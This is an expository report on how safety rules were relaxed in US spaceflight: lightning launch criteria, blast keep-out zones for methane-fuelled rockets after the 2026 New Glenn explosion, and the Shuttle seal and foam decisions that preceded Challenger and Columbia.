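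A smaller study examined a false alarm. On some summer mornings, field mill readings exceeded the limit of 1,000 volts per metre just after sunrise, with no significant cloud overhead. This "sunrise effect" nearly stopped a Space Shuttle launch in 1996. NASA paid for balloon flights carrying field mills, which showed that the strong field was confined to a shallow layer near the ground, where it could not trigger lightning. The limit rose to 1,500 volts per metre, at first only for this and a few other harmless causes. The panel's rules later allowed the higher limit whatever the cause, as long as any nearby clouds were transparent or too warm to hold charge.

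A second aircraft campaign took place in the summer of 2000 and in the winter and summer of 2001. Its planners chose to study the two rules that caused the most trouble for launches, those for anvil clouds and thick cloud layers. They added instruments to record the ice and water inside the clouds, while ground radars scanned the same clouds.

The first change from the campaign made the rules stricter. The rules had placed the edge of an anvil where the radar echo fell below 10 dBZ (a logarithmic measure of how strongly a cloud reflects radar). The aircraft found electric fields strong enough to trigger lightning outside that edge, where the echo was as weak as almost 5 dBZ. In 2003 the rules moved the edge to 0 dBZ, which leaves some margin below the weakest echo where the aircraft found dangerous fields. The campaign's sponsors had hoped to make more launches possible, and they might never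 have discovered that the old edge was unsafe if they had not asked to relax the rule.

The second change, in 2005, introduced a new proxy for the field inside an anvil: volume-averaged height-integrated radar reflectivity, or VAHIRR. To calculate it, the weather team takes a point on the flight path and draws a box around it that extends 5 km to the north, south, east and west. The box starts at the altitude where the temperature is 0 °C and ends at the cloud top. Then

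VAHIRR = average reflectivity in the box × thickness of the cloud

A cloud 4 km thick with an average reflectivity of 2 dBZ scores 8 dBZ km. If the average is 3 dBZ, the score is 12 dBZ km. The score must stay below 10 dBZ km all along the flight path.

Dye, Krider and colleagues, in *Analysis of Proposed 2007-2008 Revisions to the Lightning Launch Commit Criteria*, list three conditions for using VAHIRR:

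- All of the cloud within 5 nautical miles of the flight path must be colder than 0 °C, because melting ice can produce new charge.
- The points where the team calculates the score must be at least 20 km from any active storm core or recent lightning.
- Nothing may weaken the radar signal on its way, since rain between the radar and the cloud makes a dangerous cloud look harmless.

Roeder and McNamara expected the new rule to increase launch opportunities by an average of 30% when anvil clouds were present. The average saving would be only $75,000 a year.

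### Cutting the stand-off distance

The rules also set stand-off distances, which are how far rockets must stay from the edge of a cloud. For anvil and debris clouds, the distance was often 5 nautical miles (about 9 km). In 2006, scientists proposed cutting it to 3 nautical miles (about 5.5 km). They counted any electric field above 3 kilovolts per metre as dangerous and wanted the chance of meeting one beyond the new distance to be no more than about 1 in 10,000.

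Dye and colleagues drew their evidence from aircraft passes through 18 anvil clouds and 11 debris clouds. Deep inside some anvils, the electric field exceeded tens of kilovolts per metre (kV/m), but it fell below 3 kV/m before the aircraft reached the edge of the cloud. Outside the clouds, it was typically below 1 kV/m. The sample was too small for the standard statistics of extreme values, so they made their case in three other ways.

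One argument was *a fortiori*, meaning that what holds in a harder case must hold in an easier one. Rockets may fly through an anvil with a VAHIRR below 10 dBZ km, so flight three nautical miles outside the anvil, where there is no echo and VAHIRR is zero, must be safer still. Dye and colleagues admit that this argument gives no number and did not yet cover debris clouds. It is also weak because the evidence for VAHIRR came from inside clouds, where a weak echo suggests that little charge is present. In the clear air beside an anvil, the echo is zero however much charge the anvil holds. In the same paper, they announce a plan to declare VAHIRR invalid unless echoes fill at least 5 to 10% of the box, and a box in clear air would fail that test.

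Another approach used the Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. The aircraft had taken 74 readings between 6 and 12 km from a cloud edge, with a mean of 0.613 kilovolts per metre and a standard deviation of 0.213. The highest was about 1.0, a third of the danger level. To be cautious, the analysts raised both the mean and the standard deviation by three times their standard errors, to 0.687 and 0.266. A dangerous field would then lie

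(3 − 0.687) ÷ 0.266 ≈ 8.7

standard deviations above the mean, and their spreadsheet rounded the chance of that to zero. The readings bunched together more tightly than a bell curve predicts, so the curve should overstate the extremes.

But 74 readings provide little direct evidence about events as rare as 1 in 10,000. By the 3/n bound, 74 readings without a dangerous field only rule out chances above about 4%, and even that assumes the readings are independent, which readings from the same cloud are not. Any estimate of a smaller chance depends on the shape of the curve, and Dye and colleagues acknowledge that a bell curve is not the usual tool for extreme values.

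They therefore also fitted a Weibull distribution, which engineers often use for extremes, to the highest readings at each distance.

| Distance from the cloud edge | Estimated chance of a field above 3 kV/m |
|---|---|
| 0.6 km | 8 in a billion |
| 3.0 km | 0.16 in a billion |
| 5.4 km | 0.003 in a billion |
| 6.6 km | 0.001 in a billion |
| 9.0 km | 0.09 in a billion |
| 11.4 km | 0.65 in a billion |

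These estimates can't be taken literally. The estimate for 11.4 km is about 500 times the estimate for 6.6 km, although a cloud's field should weaken with distance, so much of the variation must come from fitting a curve to few data points. Still, even if the highest estimate beyond the new stand-off distance were too low by a factor of 100,000, the true value would meet the target.

The three analyses agree, but they all draw on the same aircraft campaign and would all be wrong if the clouds it sampled were less electrified than usual. The review was also less independent than the panel's name suggests. McNamara and colleagues list seven members for 2009, and six of them had co-written the paper that analysed the proposal. They weren't selling launches, but they were judging their own statistics. The most convincing evidence for the shorter distance is probably the simple observation that,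 in all these passes, the field had fallen below the danger level before the aircraft left the cloud.

The cut took effect in 2009, with a precaution that the statistics had not shown to be necessary. When a rocket will pass 3 to 5 nautical miles from an anvil still attached to its storm, the old three-hour wait after lightning still applies unless the nearby part of the anvil is colder than 0 °C.

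### Two answers about flying through anvils

The other proposal of 2006 was to use VAHIRR for debris clouds as well as anvils. In an unpublished analysis, Harry Koons had estimated the chance of a dangerous field in an anvil that passed the VAHIRR test at less than 1 in 10,000. The analysts had too little data on debris clouds to repeat his method. Instead, they thinned out the readings so that measurements taken moments apart would count for less, and fitted a Weibull distribution to those with a VAHIRR between 5 and 15 dBZ km. They did the same for anvils for comparison.

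The debris clouds easily met the target, but the anvils, which rockets were already allowed to fly through, did not. The figures for anvils ranged from 2 to 6 in 1,000, depending on the radar used, and were at least 20 times the target.

Dye and colleagues answered that Koons's method was more rigorous, and that the comparison strongly supported treating debris clouds as at least as safe as anvils. This is a reasonable defence of the new proposal, but it supports the existing anvil rule less well, because that rule's safety then depended on an analysis that outsiders could not read. A partial explanation, which the paper does not offer, is that the second analysis included clouds that scored up to 15, while the rule allows only those below 10, so it may have counted dangerous clouds that no rocket could legally enter.

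The disagreement has since narrowed but not disappeared. Willett and colleagues report a later analysis of the same flights, using a simpler radar measure that has replaced VAHIRR. In that analysis, the chance of a dangerous field in detached anvils that pass the new test is below 2.8 in 1,000, and probably below 9 in 100,000. The probable figure meets the target of 1 in 10,000, but the firm upper limit is 28 times the target.

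### What else changed in 2009, and what could not

The 2009 rules also dropped a provision that had allowed a team to ignore seven other rules if the electric field along the whole flight path had stayed below a critical level for 15 minutes. This was in principle the best test, because it measured the hazard directly, but nobody could carry it out. Fields near storms change quickly from place to place and minute to minute, so a team would have needed a large fleet of aircraft with field mills. Those aircraft would have had to withdraw to about 10 nautical miles away some 12 minutes before take-off, so their last readings would often have been out of date by the time the rocket flew. Removing the provision therefore did not reduce protection.

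The new rules came into force on 24 October 2009. On 23 November, an Atlas rocket lifted off in weather that would have prevented a launch under the old rules. McNamara and colleagues estimate that this avoided a one-day delay costing $1.4 million, nearly 19 times the yearly saving expected from the 2005 change.

The panel kept the rule on thick cloud layers, although it was the rule most in need of better data. It keeps rockets out of layers at least 4,500 feet (1.4 km) thick that contain air between 0 and −20 °C. As far as anyone knows, the rule has always given warning when a triggered strike was possible, but far more than 80% of its warnings are false alarms, and it often delays launches. The second aircraft campaign scheduled flights for the season when such clouds are usually common, but a drought prevented them from forming. Without measurements, the panel had no grounds to relax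 the rule. By 2016 it had added one cautious exception, for layers with radar echoes below 0 dBZ near the flight path. This exception was supported by the flights of the early 1990s, which found no strong electric fields in thick layers when the echoes were weak.

### How relaxation changed the rest of the rules

After more than two decades of revisions, the panel's most obvious lesson is that relaxing the rules made them complicated. Each new exception needs its own measurements, and the old, wider rule has to remain for launch sites that can't make them. The rule on detached anvils, for example, has separate provisions for flying through the cloud, within 3 nautical miles of it, and between 3 and 10 nautical miles from it. It sets waits of 30 minutes, three hours or four hours, with exceptions based on temperature, radar and field mills. Willett and colleagues consider such complexity unavoidable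 if more launches are to go ahead at the same level of safety, and they include charts to help weather teams apply four of the rules.

How hard a rule is to apply matters because the 1987 accident began with people applying a rule badly. VAHIRR was hard to calculate by hand during a countdown, so teams used a shortcut that overestimated it. This was safe but prevented some launches that the new rule was meant to allow. The panel replaced VAHIRR with maximum radar reflectivity (MRR), which is easier to get right because it is just the strongest echo in a box around the flight path, nearly the same width as VAHIRR's.

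Some rules are safe only if operators also obey others. The rules once treated an attached anvil as part of its parent storm, so a rocket had to stay as far from the anvil as from the storm. The panel relaxed this by writing a separate, milder rule for anvils, which relies on the cumulus rule to keep rockets away from the storm core. Similarly, the analysts who set the MRR limit left out measurements taken close to storm cores or recent lightning, since other rules forbid flight there. The exception for thick layers also relies on the rules for cumulus clouds, ground-level fields and weather fronts.

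If a later panel relaxed the cumulus rule using only evidence about cumulus clouds, it could make the anvil rule unsafe even though the anvil rule itself hadn't changed. The rover's wheel grease had the same problem, because it was safe only as long as a battery rule kept the rover parked in the cold. The lightning panel addresses this by identifying the rules that depend on each other in its published rationale. The operator must satisfy all of them at the moment of launch, and the MRR calculation has its own minimum distances from storm cores and lightning.

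The panel obtained most of the data behind the radar limits in Florida, and it is also less confident about the rules elsewhere. Clouds build up and lose their charge differently in other climates. In New Mexico, researchers have found anvils in which layers of charge at the cloud's edge interacted with charge inside and strengthened the electric field, an effect that nobody has seen in the Florida anvils. Scientists have hardly studied debris clouds in most places. Yet the same rules apply at federal launch sites from Virginia to Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, adopted them in 2006, according to NASA. When the FAA amended its version in 2011 to allow more launches, it used a fast procedure for changes that it expects nobody to oppose. Nobody had repeated the Florida flights at the other sites, so the relaxed rules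 cover a wider range of conditions than the evidence for them does.

NASA (2023) approved the current version, NASA-STD-4010A, in September 2023. It still requires clear and convincing evidence and keeps the 3-nautical-mile distance. A rocket may fly through an anvil only if the MRR stays below 7.5 dBZ and the nearby cloud is colder than 0 °C, or, if the anvil is detached, after a wait of several hours. The thick-cloud rule remains, but it now has a second exception for layers whose MRR has stayed below 7.5 dBZ for the past hour. An operator who prefers a different rule must show that it is at least as safe.

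NASA states that no rocket launched in the United States has been hit by natural or triggered lightning since Atlas/Centaur-67. This is good evidence for the rules as a whole, but weaker evidence for the relaxations. Even 1,000 launches without a strike would show only that the risk is below about 3 in 1,000 per launch. Most rockets also take off in weather that the old rules would have allowed. Only launches that the old rules would have stopped, such as the Atlas launch of November 2009, test a relaxation.

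## Blast zones around methane-fuelled rockets

Before a fuelled rocket fires its engines at Cape Canaveral, the US Space Force closes the area around the pad in case the rocket explodes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Blue Origin Rocket Explosion the Largest Ever at Cape Canaveral* lists the amount of fuel and the wind direction among the factors that set the size of this "blast damage area". For rockets that burn liquid methane with liquid oxygen, such as SpaceX's Starship and Blue Origin's New Glenn, the Space Force assumes that the propellants could explode with the force of an equal weight of TNT. It expects to relax this assumption, and government engineers have been blowing up tanks of propellant to measure how violent such explosions are.

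### Why methane counts at its full weight

Engineers describe an explosion by its TNT equivalent, the weight of TNT that would produce the same blast. For a rocket, they multiply the combined weight of fuel and oxygen by a fraction, which depends mostly on how much of the two they expect to mix before something ignites them. Reveles, Bangham and colleagues (2018), in *Results from Gaseous Methane/Oxygen Mixture Testing*, give the US Defense Department's fractions for older propellants. Kerosene and oxygen count as 10% of their weight. For hydrogen and oxygen, the TNT equivalent is the larger of

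0.14 × W and 8 × W^(2/3)

where W is the total weight of propellant in pounds. The second expression is larger up to about 187,000 pounds. A 2,000-pound load of hydrogen and oxygen therefore counts as 63% of its weight, but a large rocket's load counts as only 14%.

These fractions are low because hydrogen and kerosene mix badly with liquid oxygen. Liquid hydrogen is cold enough to freeze oxygen, and liquid oxygen is cold enough to freeze kerosene. But methane and oxygen are liquid at similar temperatures and dissolve in each other completely. Blackwood describes the mixture as a sensitive high explosive in *An Interim Set of TNT Curves for LOX/LNG Explosions*. In preliminary tests, the mixture produced higher pressures than a similar mass of C-4, a military plastic explosive.

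The Space Force treats the propellant as its full weight in TNT, but a larger explosion is physically possible. Burning a tonne of methane with the four tonnes of oxygen it needs releases about 50 gigajoules, or 10 gigajoules per tonne of mixture, whereas a tonne of TNT is counted as about 4.2. If all of that energy went into the blast, the Space Force's assumption would correspond to about 40% of the propellant exploding at once. The assumption is conservative only if less than that explodes in a real accident, and engineers had few large-scale measurements of how much would.

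In 2023, FAA manager Brian Rushforth told an advisory group that the agency had added "a degree of conservatism" because it did not have a firm TNT equivalent for methane. SpaceNews reports that he hoped to relax the requirements if tests showed they were too strict.

TNT is also an imperfect model of a propellant explosion. Reveles and colleagues ignited balloons up to 16 feet wide that contained methane and oxygen gas. In most tests, the flame first spread at about 600 feet per second, then became a detonation that travelled at 5,000 feet per second or more. Formulas based on TNT overestimated the pressure close to the balloons but matched the measurements further away. This is reassuring for keep-out zones, whose edges are far from the rocket. However, the researchers warned that the formulas might be less accurate for explosions of cold liquid methane and oxygen.

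### What a smaller fraction would change

A blast wave weakens as it spreads. The distance at which its pressure falls to a given level grows with the cube root of the TNT equivalent:

distance ∝ (fraction × W)^(1/3)

An explosion eight times as large therefore reaches only twice as far. If the Space Force counted methane rockets at 25% of their weight instead of 100%, the radius of each zone would shrink to about 63% of its present size (the cube root of 0.25), and the area to about 40%.

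For a New Glenn test in May 2026, the zone was 7,174 feet (2.2 km) in diameter. Klotz's *New Glenn Launchpad Explosion Yields Silver Lining* makes clear that this was the size of the zone before the test, although FOX 35 Orlando's *What's next for Blue Origin?* (2026) presents it as the extent of the damage when the rocket exploded. The table shows how the diameter would change with the fraction, ignoring the fact that New Glenn's upper stage burns hydrogen.

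| TNT equivalent as a share of propellant weight | Diameter of the zone | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (current assumption) | 7,174 feet | 3.8 km² |
| 25% | 4,520 feet | 1.5 km² |
| 14% (as for a large hydrogen rocket) | 3,730 feet | 1.0 km² |
| 10% (as for kerosene) | 3,330 feet | 0.8 km² |

Starship's blast zone would be about 12,000 feet at the full weight. It would be about 7,600 feet at 25% of that weight, only slightly larger than New Glenn's current zone.

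Much of the burden of a wide zone falls on people who have nothing to do with the rocket. Nobody may enter the zone during a hazardous operation, so a company whose pad lies inside a neighbour's zone has to stop work there. In 2023 a NASA official told another advisory group that her agency and the Space Force were studying what precautions adjacent pads might need. Closures will also become more frequent. The Space Force supported 109 launches from its Florida range in 2025 and expects between 500 and 1,000 a year there by 2036, or almost three a day at the upper end. The estimated explosive yield also affects companies that fly methane rockets, because the FAA uses it to help calculate how much insurance they need.

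Smaller zones would give neighbouring companies more working time, but their staff would also be among the people closest to an explosion if the new fraction proved too low.

### Blowing up tanks in Florida

As with the lightning rules, the agencies are measuring the hazard before they change the number. In 2023 the FAA planned to drop steel containers of methane and oxygen from a 43-metre crane at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, and later to vary the speed of impact. These drops resemble a rocket falling back to the ground.

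A joint programme by NASA, the FAA and the Space Force studies failures inside the rocket. NASA built test tanks in which a single wall, called a common bulkhead, separates the methane from the oxygen. In some tests engineers break this wall, and in others they simulate a break in the transfer tube, which carries propellant from the upper tank down through the lower one. They then detonate the mixing liquids and measure the blast wave, heat and fragments.

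The tests began at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in January 2026 with two charges of C-4, an explosive whose blast is already well understood. In February the team filled four tanks with propellant, keeping the liquid fuel and oxidiser apart, and detonated each tank with C-4. Comparing these results with those of later tests should show how much of the blast comes from mixing.

The programme uses three sizes of tank, holding 100, 2,000 and 20,000 pounds of propellant. In March NASA planned only one test at the largest size. By 26 August, according to Aerospace America, the team had carried out 16 detonations, the largest using about 20,000 pounds (9,000 kg), and planned three more of that size before finishing on 16 September.

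The largest tests used roughly 1% or less of the propellant in New Glenn or Starship, which each carry hundreds of thousands of kilograms of methane and several times as much oxygen. Engineers can use the cube-root law to scale up the blast distances, which grow only 4.6 times when the yield grows a hundredfold. But they can't use it to predict whether the same fraction of the propellant will mix in a full-size rocket.

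For hydrogen, the Defense Department's formula assumes that the fraction falls with size, from 63% at 2,000 pounds to 29% at 20,000 and 14% in a large rocket. If methane follows a similar pattern, a fraction taken directly from the largest Eglin tests would be conservative. However, methane mixes completely with liquid oxygen while hydrogen mixes poorly, so the pattern may not apply to methane. Testing at three sizes lets the engineers look for a trend, but they will learn little from a handful of large explosions about how much the yield varies from one to the next.

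Aerospace America reports early findings on distant sound rather than yield. Kent Gee, a physicist at Brigham Young University, had student teams place microphones up to 30 km from the explosions. He found that wind, temperature, humidity and hills can affect the strength of the pressure waves, and that trees and ground cover absorbed more sound than he expected.

### The New Glenn explosion

While the Eglin tests were under way, a full-size methane rocket, Blue Origin's New Glenn, exploded by accident. It happened at about 9 p.m. on 28 May 2026, during a pre-launch hot-fire test, in which the engines run while the rocket stays on the pad. Blue Origin later said that a faulty oxygen valve was the likely cause. The FAA told SpacePolicyOnline that the test was outside the activities it licenses (*Repercussions of New Glenn's Explosion Still Coming Into Focus*, 2026), so the people nearby depended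 on the Space Force's precautions.

Nobody was hurt in the explosion, though the range commander, Colonel Brian Chatman, called it the largest ever at the Cape. In the Miami Herald's *Space Force digs in to uncover extent of Blue Origin New Glenn* (2026), he says that his teams had accounted for everyone within half an hour. SpaceX launched a rocket from a pad six miles to the north less than 12 hours later. Chatman acknowledged that the outcome could have been different at a pad with closer neighbours, such as the one where SpaceX is building a Starship tower beside its existing Falcon pad.

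The explosion almost completely destroyed the rocket, damaged the base of the pad's large gantry and wrecked a lightning tower, according to Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin vows to resume New Glenn flights by year’s end* (2026). The pad's propellant tanks and water tower survived in good condition. Debris landed as far as half a mile away, inside the zone, which extended about 0.7 miles from the pad.

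The blast also broke windows at Hangar C, a museum building, and bent a garage door at a weather-balloon facility. Chatman did not say how far away these buildings were, but he told reporters five days after the explosion that his teams had so far inspected only the facilities around the edge of the zone, so this damage was probably near the edge or beyond it.

In August, Elizabeth Silber of Sandia National Laboratories and her colleagues published an estimate of the explosion's yield in *The Seismic Record*. They used infrasound, sound too low for people to hear. At least 36 stations detected the infrasound, the farthest nearly 1,700 km away in Texas. Live Science's *Blue Origin rocket explosion sent sound waves 1,000 miles across the US* gives their result as 0.131 kilotons, or 131 tonnes of TNT. They also estimated that the initial blast consumed 3% to 6% of the propellant. Silber explained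 that in a large accident some propellant can burn more slowly in the fireball instead of adding to the first blast.

The 3% to 6% can't be compared directly with the Space Force's 100%, because a tonne of mixed propellant releases more energy than a tonne of TNT. The energy figures given earlier convert this range to a TNT equivalent of roughly 7% to 14% of the propellant's weight. That is close to the fractions for kerosene and hydrogen, and far below what the Space Force assumed.

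However, infrasound measures a blast only indirectly. Researchers have to estimate the energy at the pad from waves that have travelled through hundreds of kilometres of changing air. If the true yield was three times their estimate, the TNT equivalent would be between 21% and 43% of the propellant's weight, still less than half of the current assumption but quite possibly above 25%. Pressure readings from close to the pad would be better evidence for the size of a keep-out zone.

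### How far the zone could shrink

Chatman said that the explosion showed "we have the right approach", and that the data would allow the Space Force to shrink the zone. The lack of injuries shows that the zone was large enough for this explosion, but a smaller zone might have been large enough too. People beyond the zone were also sheltering in place, so the zone was not the only protection. If the Space Force shrank the zone and also stopped asking people outside it to shelter, the outcome in May would be much weaker evidence that those people would be safe.

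One accident is also weak evidence of how bad the next one could be. If a single explosion stays below a given yield, the formula for clean trials shows with 95% confidence only that no more than 95% of such explosions would exceed it. To show that no more than 5% would exceed it, 59 explosions would all have to stay below that yield, and they would have to be a fair sample of the ways a rocket can fail. A faulty valve during an engine test is only one of those ways. More propellant might mix if a bulkhead broke and nothing ignited the liquids for several seconds, or if a rocket fell back onto its pad just after take-off.

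The case for a smaller fraction therefore has to come mainly from the deliberate tests, in which engineers can choose the failure and let the liquids mix. The accident is more useful for checking their models. If a model based on tanks of 20,000 pounds or less also reproduces the New Glenn explosion, engineers have more reason to trust it for other full-size rockets.

Debris, rather than the blast wave, may determine how far the rule can be relaxed. At 25%, the edge of New Glenn's zone would be about 2,260 feet from the pad, but debris in May landed as far as half a mile (2,640 feet) away. The cube-root law describes blast pressure, not how far fragments fly. To keep all that debris inside the zone, the Space Force would need a fraction of at least 40% or a separate minimum distance for debris.

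The broken windows suggest that a more accurate fraction would remove a safety margin. The Space Force sets the edge of the zone by the pressure that would reach it if the full weight of propellant exploded like TNT. The May explosion had a yield of 7% to 14%, so that pressure reached only about half as far as the edge, or less. If Hangar C is near the edge, its windows broke at a lower pressure than the rule tolerates there. If the Space Force adopted a fraction that matched the real yield, a similar explosion would expose people just outside the new edge to a stronger blast than the one that hit Hangar C. It could avoid this by keeping the fraction well above the measured yields, or by lowering the pressure it tolerates at the edge.

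The Space Force could also shrink the zone in stages, starting with hot-fire tests, in which the rocket stays on the pad and so cannot fall back onto it. Chatman has said only that the zone will come in "to some level", without giving a figure or date. As of early October 2026, the Space Force does not appear to have announced a replacement for the 100% assumption.

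## Space Shuttle seals and foam

NASA twice relaxed a rule on the Space Shuttle without learning much more about the hazard. The Shuttle's designers did not expect hot gas to touch the rubber seals in its booster rockets, and its requirements prohibited the fuel tank from shedding debris. But on flight after flight, gas reached the seals or foam fell off the tank without hurting anyone, and managers came to accept both problems. A failed seal destroyed Challenger in January 1986, and a piece of foam fatally damaged Columbia in January 2003. Each accident killed all seven people on board.

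### The booster joint

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the Shuttle's two boosters in segments, which workers stacked at the launch site. The lower rim of each segment slid into a slot in the top of the one below, and two rubber O-rings, each 0.28 inches (7 mm) thick, sealed this "field joint". The primary O-ring had to hold back the gas, and the secondary was a backup. A layer of putty shielded both rings from the heat of the burning fuel. At ignition, the rising pressure was supposed to force the primary ring into the gap and seal it.

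Thiokol also expected the pressure to close the gap. A 1977 test showed that the gap opened instead, according to the Rogers Commission's 1986 report on the Challenger accident. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged would be "unacceptable". Thiokol doubted that the movement would cause serious problems, and NASA kept the basic design but used larger O-rings and thicker shims.

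In 1982 Marshall's managers accepted that the secondary ring might not work once the joint had opened. They reclassified the joint as a single point of failure, meaning a leak past the primary ring could destroy the vehicle. NASA's rules required a backup for such a part, so the Shuttle programme waived the requirement in March 1983, about a week before the next launch. Managers at Marshall and Thiokol continued to count the secondary ring as protection.

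### How erosion became acceptable

Inspectors found the first eroded O-ring after the second Shuttle flight, in November 1981. Hot gas had burned away 0.053 inches of a primary ring. NASA did not discuss this at the review before the next flight.

After a February 1984 flight returned with two more eroded rings, Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas through a hole in the putty could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away still sealed at 3,000 pounds per square inch. Marshall concluded in its problem report that erosion was "not a constraint to future launches". The accepted depth had risen from zero to about a third of the ring's thickness, and it was only 5% less than the deepest cut that Marshall relied on.

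Later tests showed that a ring could seal with 0.125 inches missing. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, compared this with the 0.053 inches lost from the worst field joint and told the Commission that the margin was "a factor of two and a half". Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, rejected this reasoning. He argued that if a new bridge carries its expected load but a beam cracks a third of the way through, the design has failed rather than shown a safety factor of three, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all.

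The limit of 0.090 inches also applied only if the primary ring sealed, because gas that gets past the ring keeps flowing and burns away more rubber. In June 1985 inspectors opened a joint near the nozzle of a booster that had flown in April. The primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches. The secondary ring had stopped the gas but had lost 0.032 inches. By then Thiokol had lowered its predicted maximum to 0.070 inches, less than half the primary ring's actual erosion.

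Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, told Mulloy that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle joint, it should also have been suspect for the field joints. Mulloy replied that the ring had probably never been able to seal, and that a test had not revealed the fault because the pressure was too low. NASA's remedy was to test the nozzle joints at a higher pressure.

### A launch constraint and a leak check

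In July 1985 Mulloy placed a launch constraint on the next flight and all later ones. Under Marshall's own definition, such a problem blocked launches until engineers had resolved it or had enough reason to conclude that it would not recur on the next flight. Mulloy instead treated the constraint as a duty to discuss the latest damage and check that it was within NASA's experience. He waived it for six flights in a row, and five of them returned with signs of heat or hot gas on their seals. Each flight added to the experience he used to judge the next one, so the standard could only become looser.

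In December, Marshall asked Thiokol to close long-standing problems. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, proposed closing this one although his team was still looking for a solution. He told the Commission he did so "because I was asked to do it". Marshall's quality staff then mistakenly marked the problem as closed five days before Challenger's launch, and the constraint did not come up at the final review. NASA's senior managers apparently never knew it existed.

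Another protection was a subsystem-status check. In August 1985 the booster managers told NASA headquarters that the Shuttle was safe to fly if every joint was clean, squeezed its O-rings enough and passed a leak check at 200 pounds per square inch. For the leak check, technicians pumped air between the two rings to see whether they held it. But this did not test the movement that worried Ray, because the joint had not yet opened under the pressure of ignition.

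The check also made erosion more common, because the air blew holes in the putty. The Rogers Commission found damage in the nozzle joints on 12% of flights when technicians used 50 pounds per square inch, and on 88% when they used 200. NASA and Thiokol knew this but accepted it, because at low pressure the putty could hold the air by itself and hide a leaking ring.

### The temperature record

In January 1985 NASA launched a Shuttle whose joints were at 53 °F (12 °C), the coldest of any launch until then. Hot gas got past the primary O-ring in two field joints. In response, Thiokol squeezed O-rings between metal plates, then moved the plates apart to imitate the joint opening at ignition. At 100 °F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75 °F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 °F it had not recovered after ten minutes. A real joint opens fully in 0.6 seconds. In flight, gas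 pressure helps push the ring into place, so the test did not prove that a cold joint must leak, but it gave engineers a physical reason to worry about launching in the cold.

On 27 January 1986, the evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53 °F. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the company's executives and Marshall's project managers rejected a delay. In the discussion that evening, the managers compared only the flights with damaged field joints. There had been seven, at temperatures from 53 to 75 °F, and they showed no clear pattern. The Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights:

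| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with damaged field-joint O-rings |
|---|---|---|
| 63 °F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66 °F or above | 20 | 3 |

One of the 20 warmer flights lost its boosters at sea, so inspectors saw the joints of only 23 flights. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damaged field joints would be about 1 in 250. Technicians had used the highest leak-check pressure on all four cold flights, which could explain the pattern, but they had also used it on 11 of the warmer flights, and only two of those had damaged field joints.

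In October 1985, gas got past two field joints on a flight at 75 °F, which seemed to count against a link between cold and seal problems. Simonoff (1999) points out that the O-rings in these two joints differed from the others because the gas had blown past them without eroding them.

In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley reanalysed the 23 flights. They used logistic regression, which fits a curve to the chance of an event that either happens or does not. For the number of damaged O-rings on each flight, the fitted curve is

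ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 × T

where p is the chance of damage to any one of the six primary field-joint rings and T is the joint temperature in °F. The curve gives 3% at 75 °F, 14% at 60 °F and 82% at 31 °F, the temperature they used for Challenger. After allowing for the further steps between a damaged ring and a lost vehicle, they estimated at least a 13% chance of catastrophic failure at 31 °F. Waiting for a temperature of 60 °F would have reduced it to about 2%.

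The 13% figure is uncertain because it relies on extending the curve 22 °F below the coldest previous flight. Even without a precise figure, the launch was clearly outside NASA's experience. Under "Prove It's Safe", the approach the lightning rules later adopted, that would have been enough reason to delay the launch.

Challenger lifted off the next morning, when the coldest part of the joint that failed was about 28 °F (−2 °C). Smoke came from the joint within a second, flame was visible after 58 seconds, and the vehicle broke up after 73 seconds.

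### Foam from the fuel tank

Foam insulation on the Shuttle's external tank kept the liquid hydrogen and oxygen inside cold and stopped ice from forming on the outside. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), debris had damaged the Shuttle on every flight, and photographs showed foam loss on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures. On average, an orbiter returned with 143 dents in its heat-resistant tiles, 31 of them more than an inch across.

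Technicians repaired the tiles between flights, and NASA gradually came to treat foam loss as a maintenance matter rather than a threat to the crew. NASA based this view on the damage it had seen, which was mostly to tiles. But foam could also hit the front edges of the wings, which were made of carbon panels that NASA had never tested against a large piece of foam.

Some of the largest pieces came from the bipod ramps, wedges of foam that workers shaped by hand around the struts near the orbiter's nose. The left ramp had shed foam on at least six flights before Columbia's last. NASA had noticed only four of these losses, and the other two came to light when the Board asked for a review of old launch pictures. None of the six had ended in disaster, but even six harmless cases provide very little evidence. With the earlier formula for clean trials,

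(1 − f)^6 = 0.05

gives a chance of disaster, f, of about 39% per loss. Six clean results can't rule out anything lower with 95% confidence.

The sixth loss of foam from the ramp, in October 2002, damaged one of the boosters. Managers had classified earlier losses from the ramp as in-flight anomalies, but they did not classify this one that way. They ordered a study instead, and its deadline slipped until after Columbia's launch.

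### A damage model outside its range

About 82 seconds after Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003, a piece of foam from the left bipod ramp hit its left wing. Boeing engineers supporting the Shuttle programme estimated the damage to the tiles with a model called Crater. Its developers had tested it on projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches, but the engineers estimated the foam at 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times as large.

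Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tiles. The engineers discounted this result because Crater usually overestimated the damage from small debris and did not account for the tiles' denser bottom layer. But they had no evidence that it would also overestimate the damage from a much larger piece. They warned managers that the strike was far outside the test data, but the warning was near the bottom of a slide whose title said the tests indicated "conservatism".

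The engineers used a different model, based on ice impacts, for the carbon panels and concluded that the foam would probably not penetrate them. In July 2003 the Board's investigators fired a 1.67-pound (0.76 kg) block of foam at one of these panels at about 530 miles per hour. It made a hole about 16 inches (40 cm) across.

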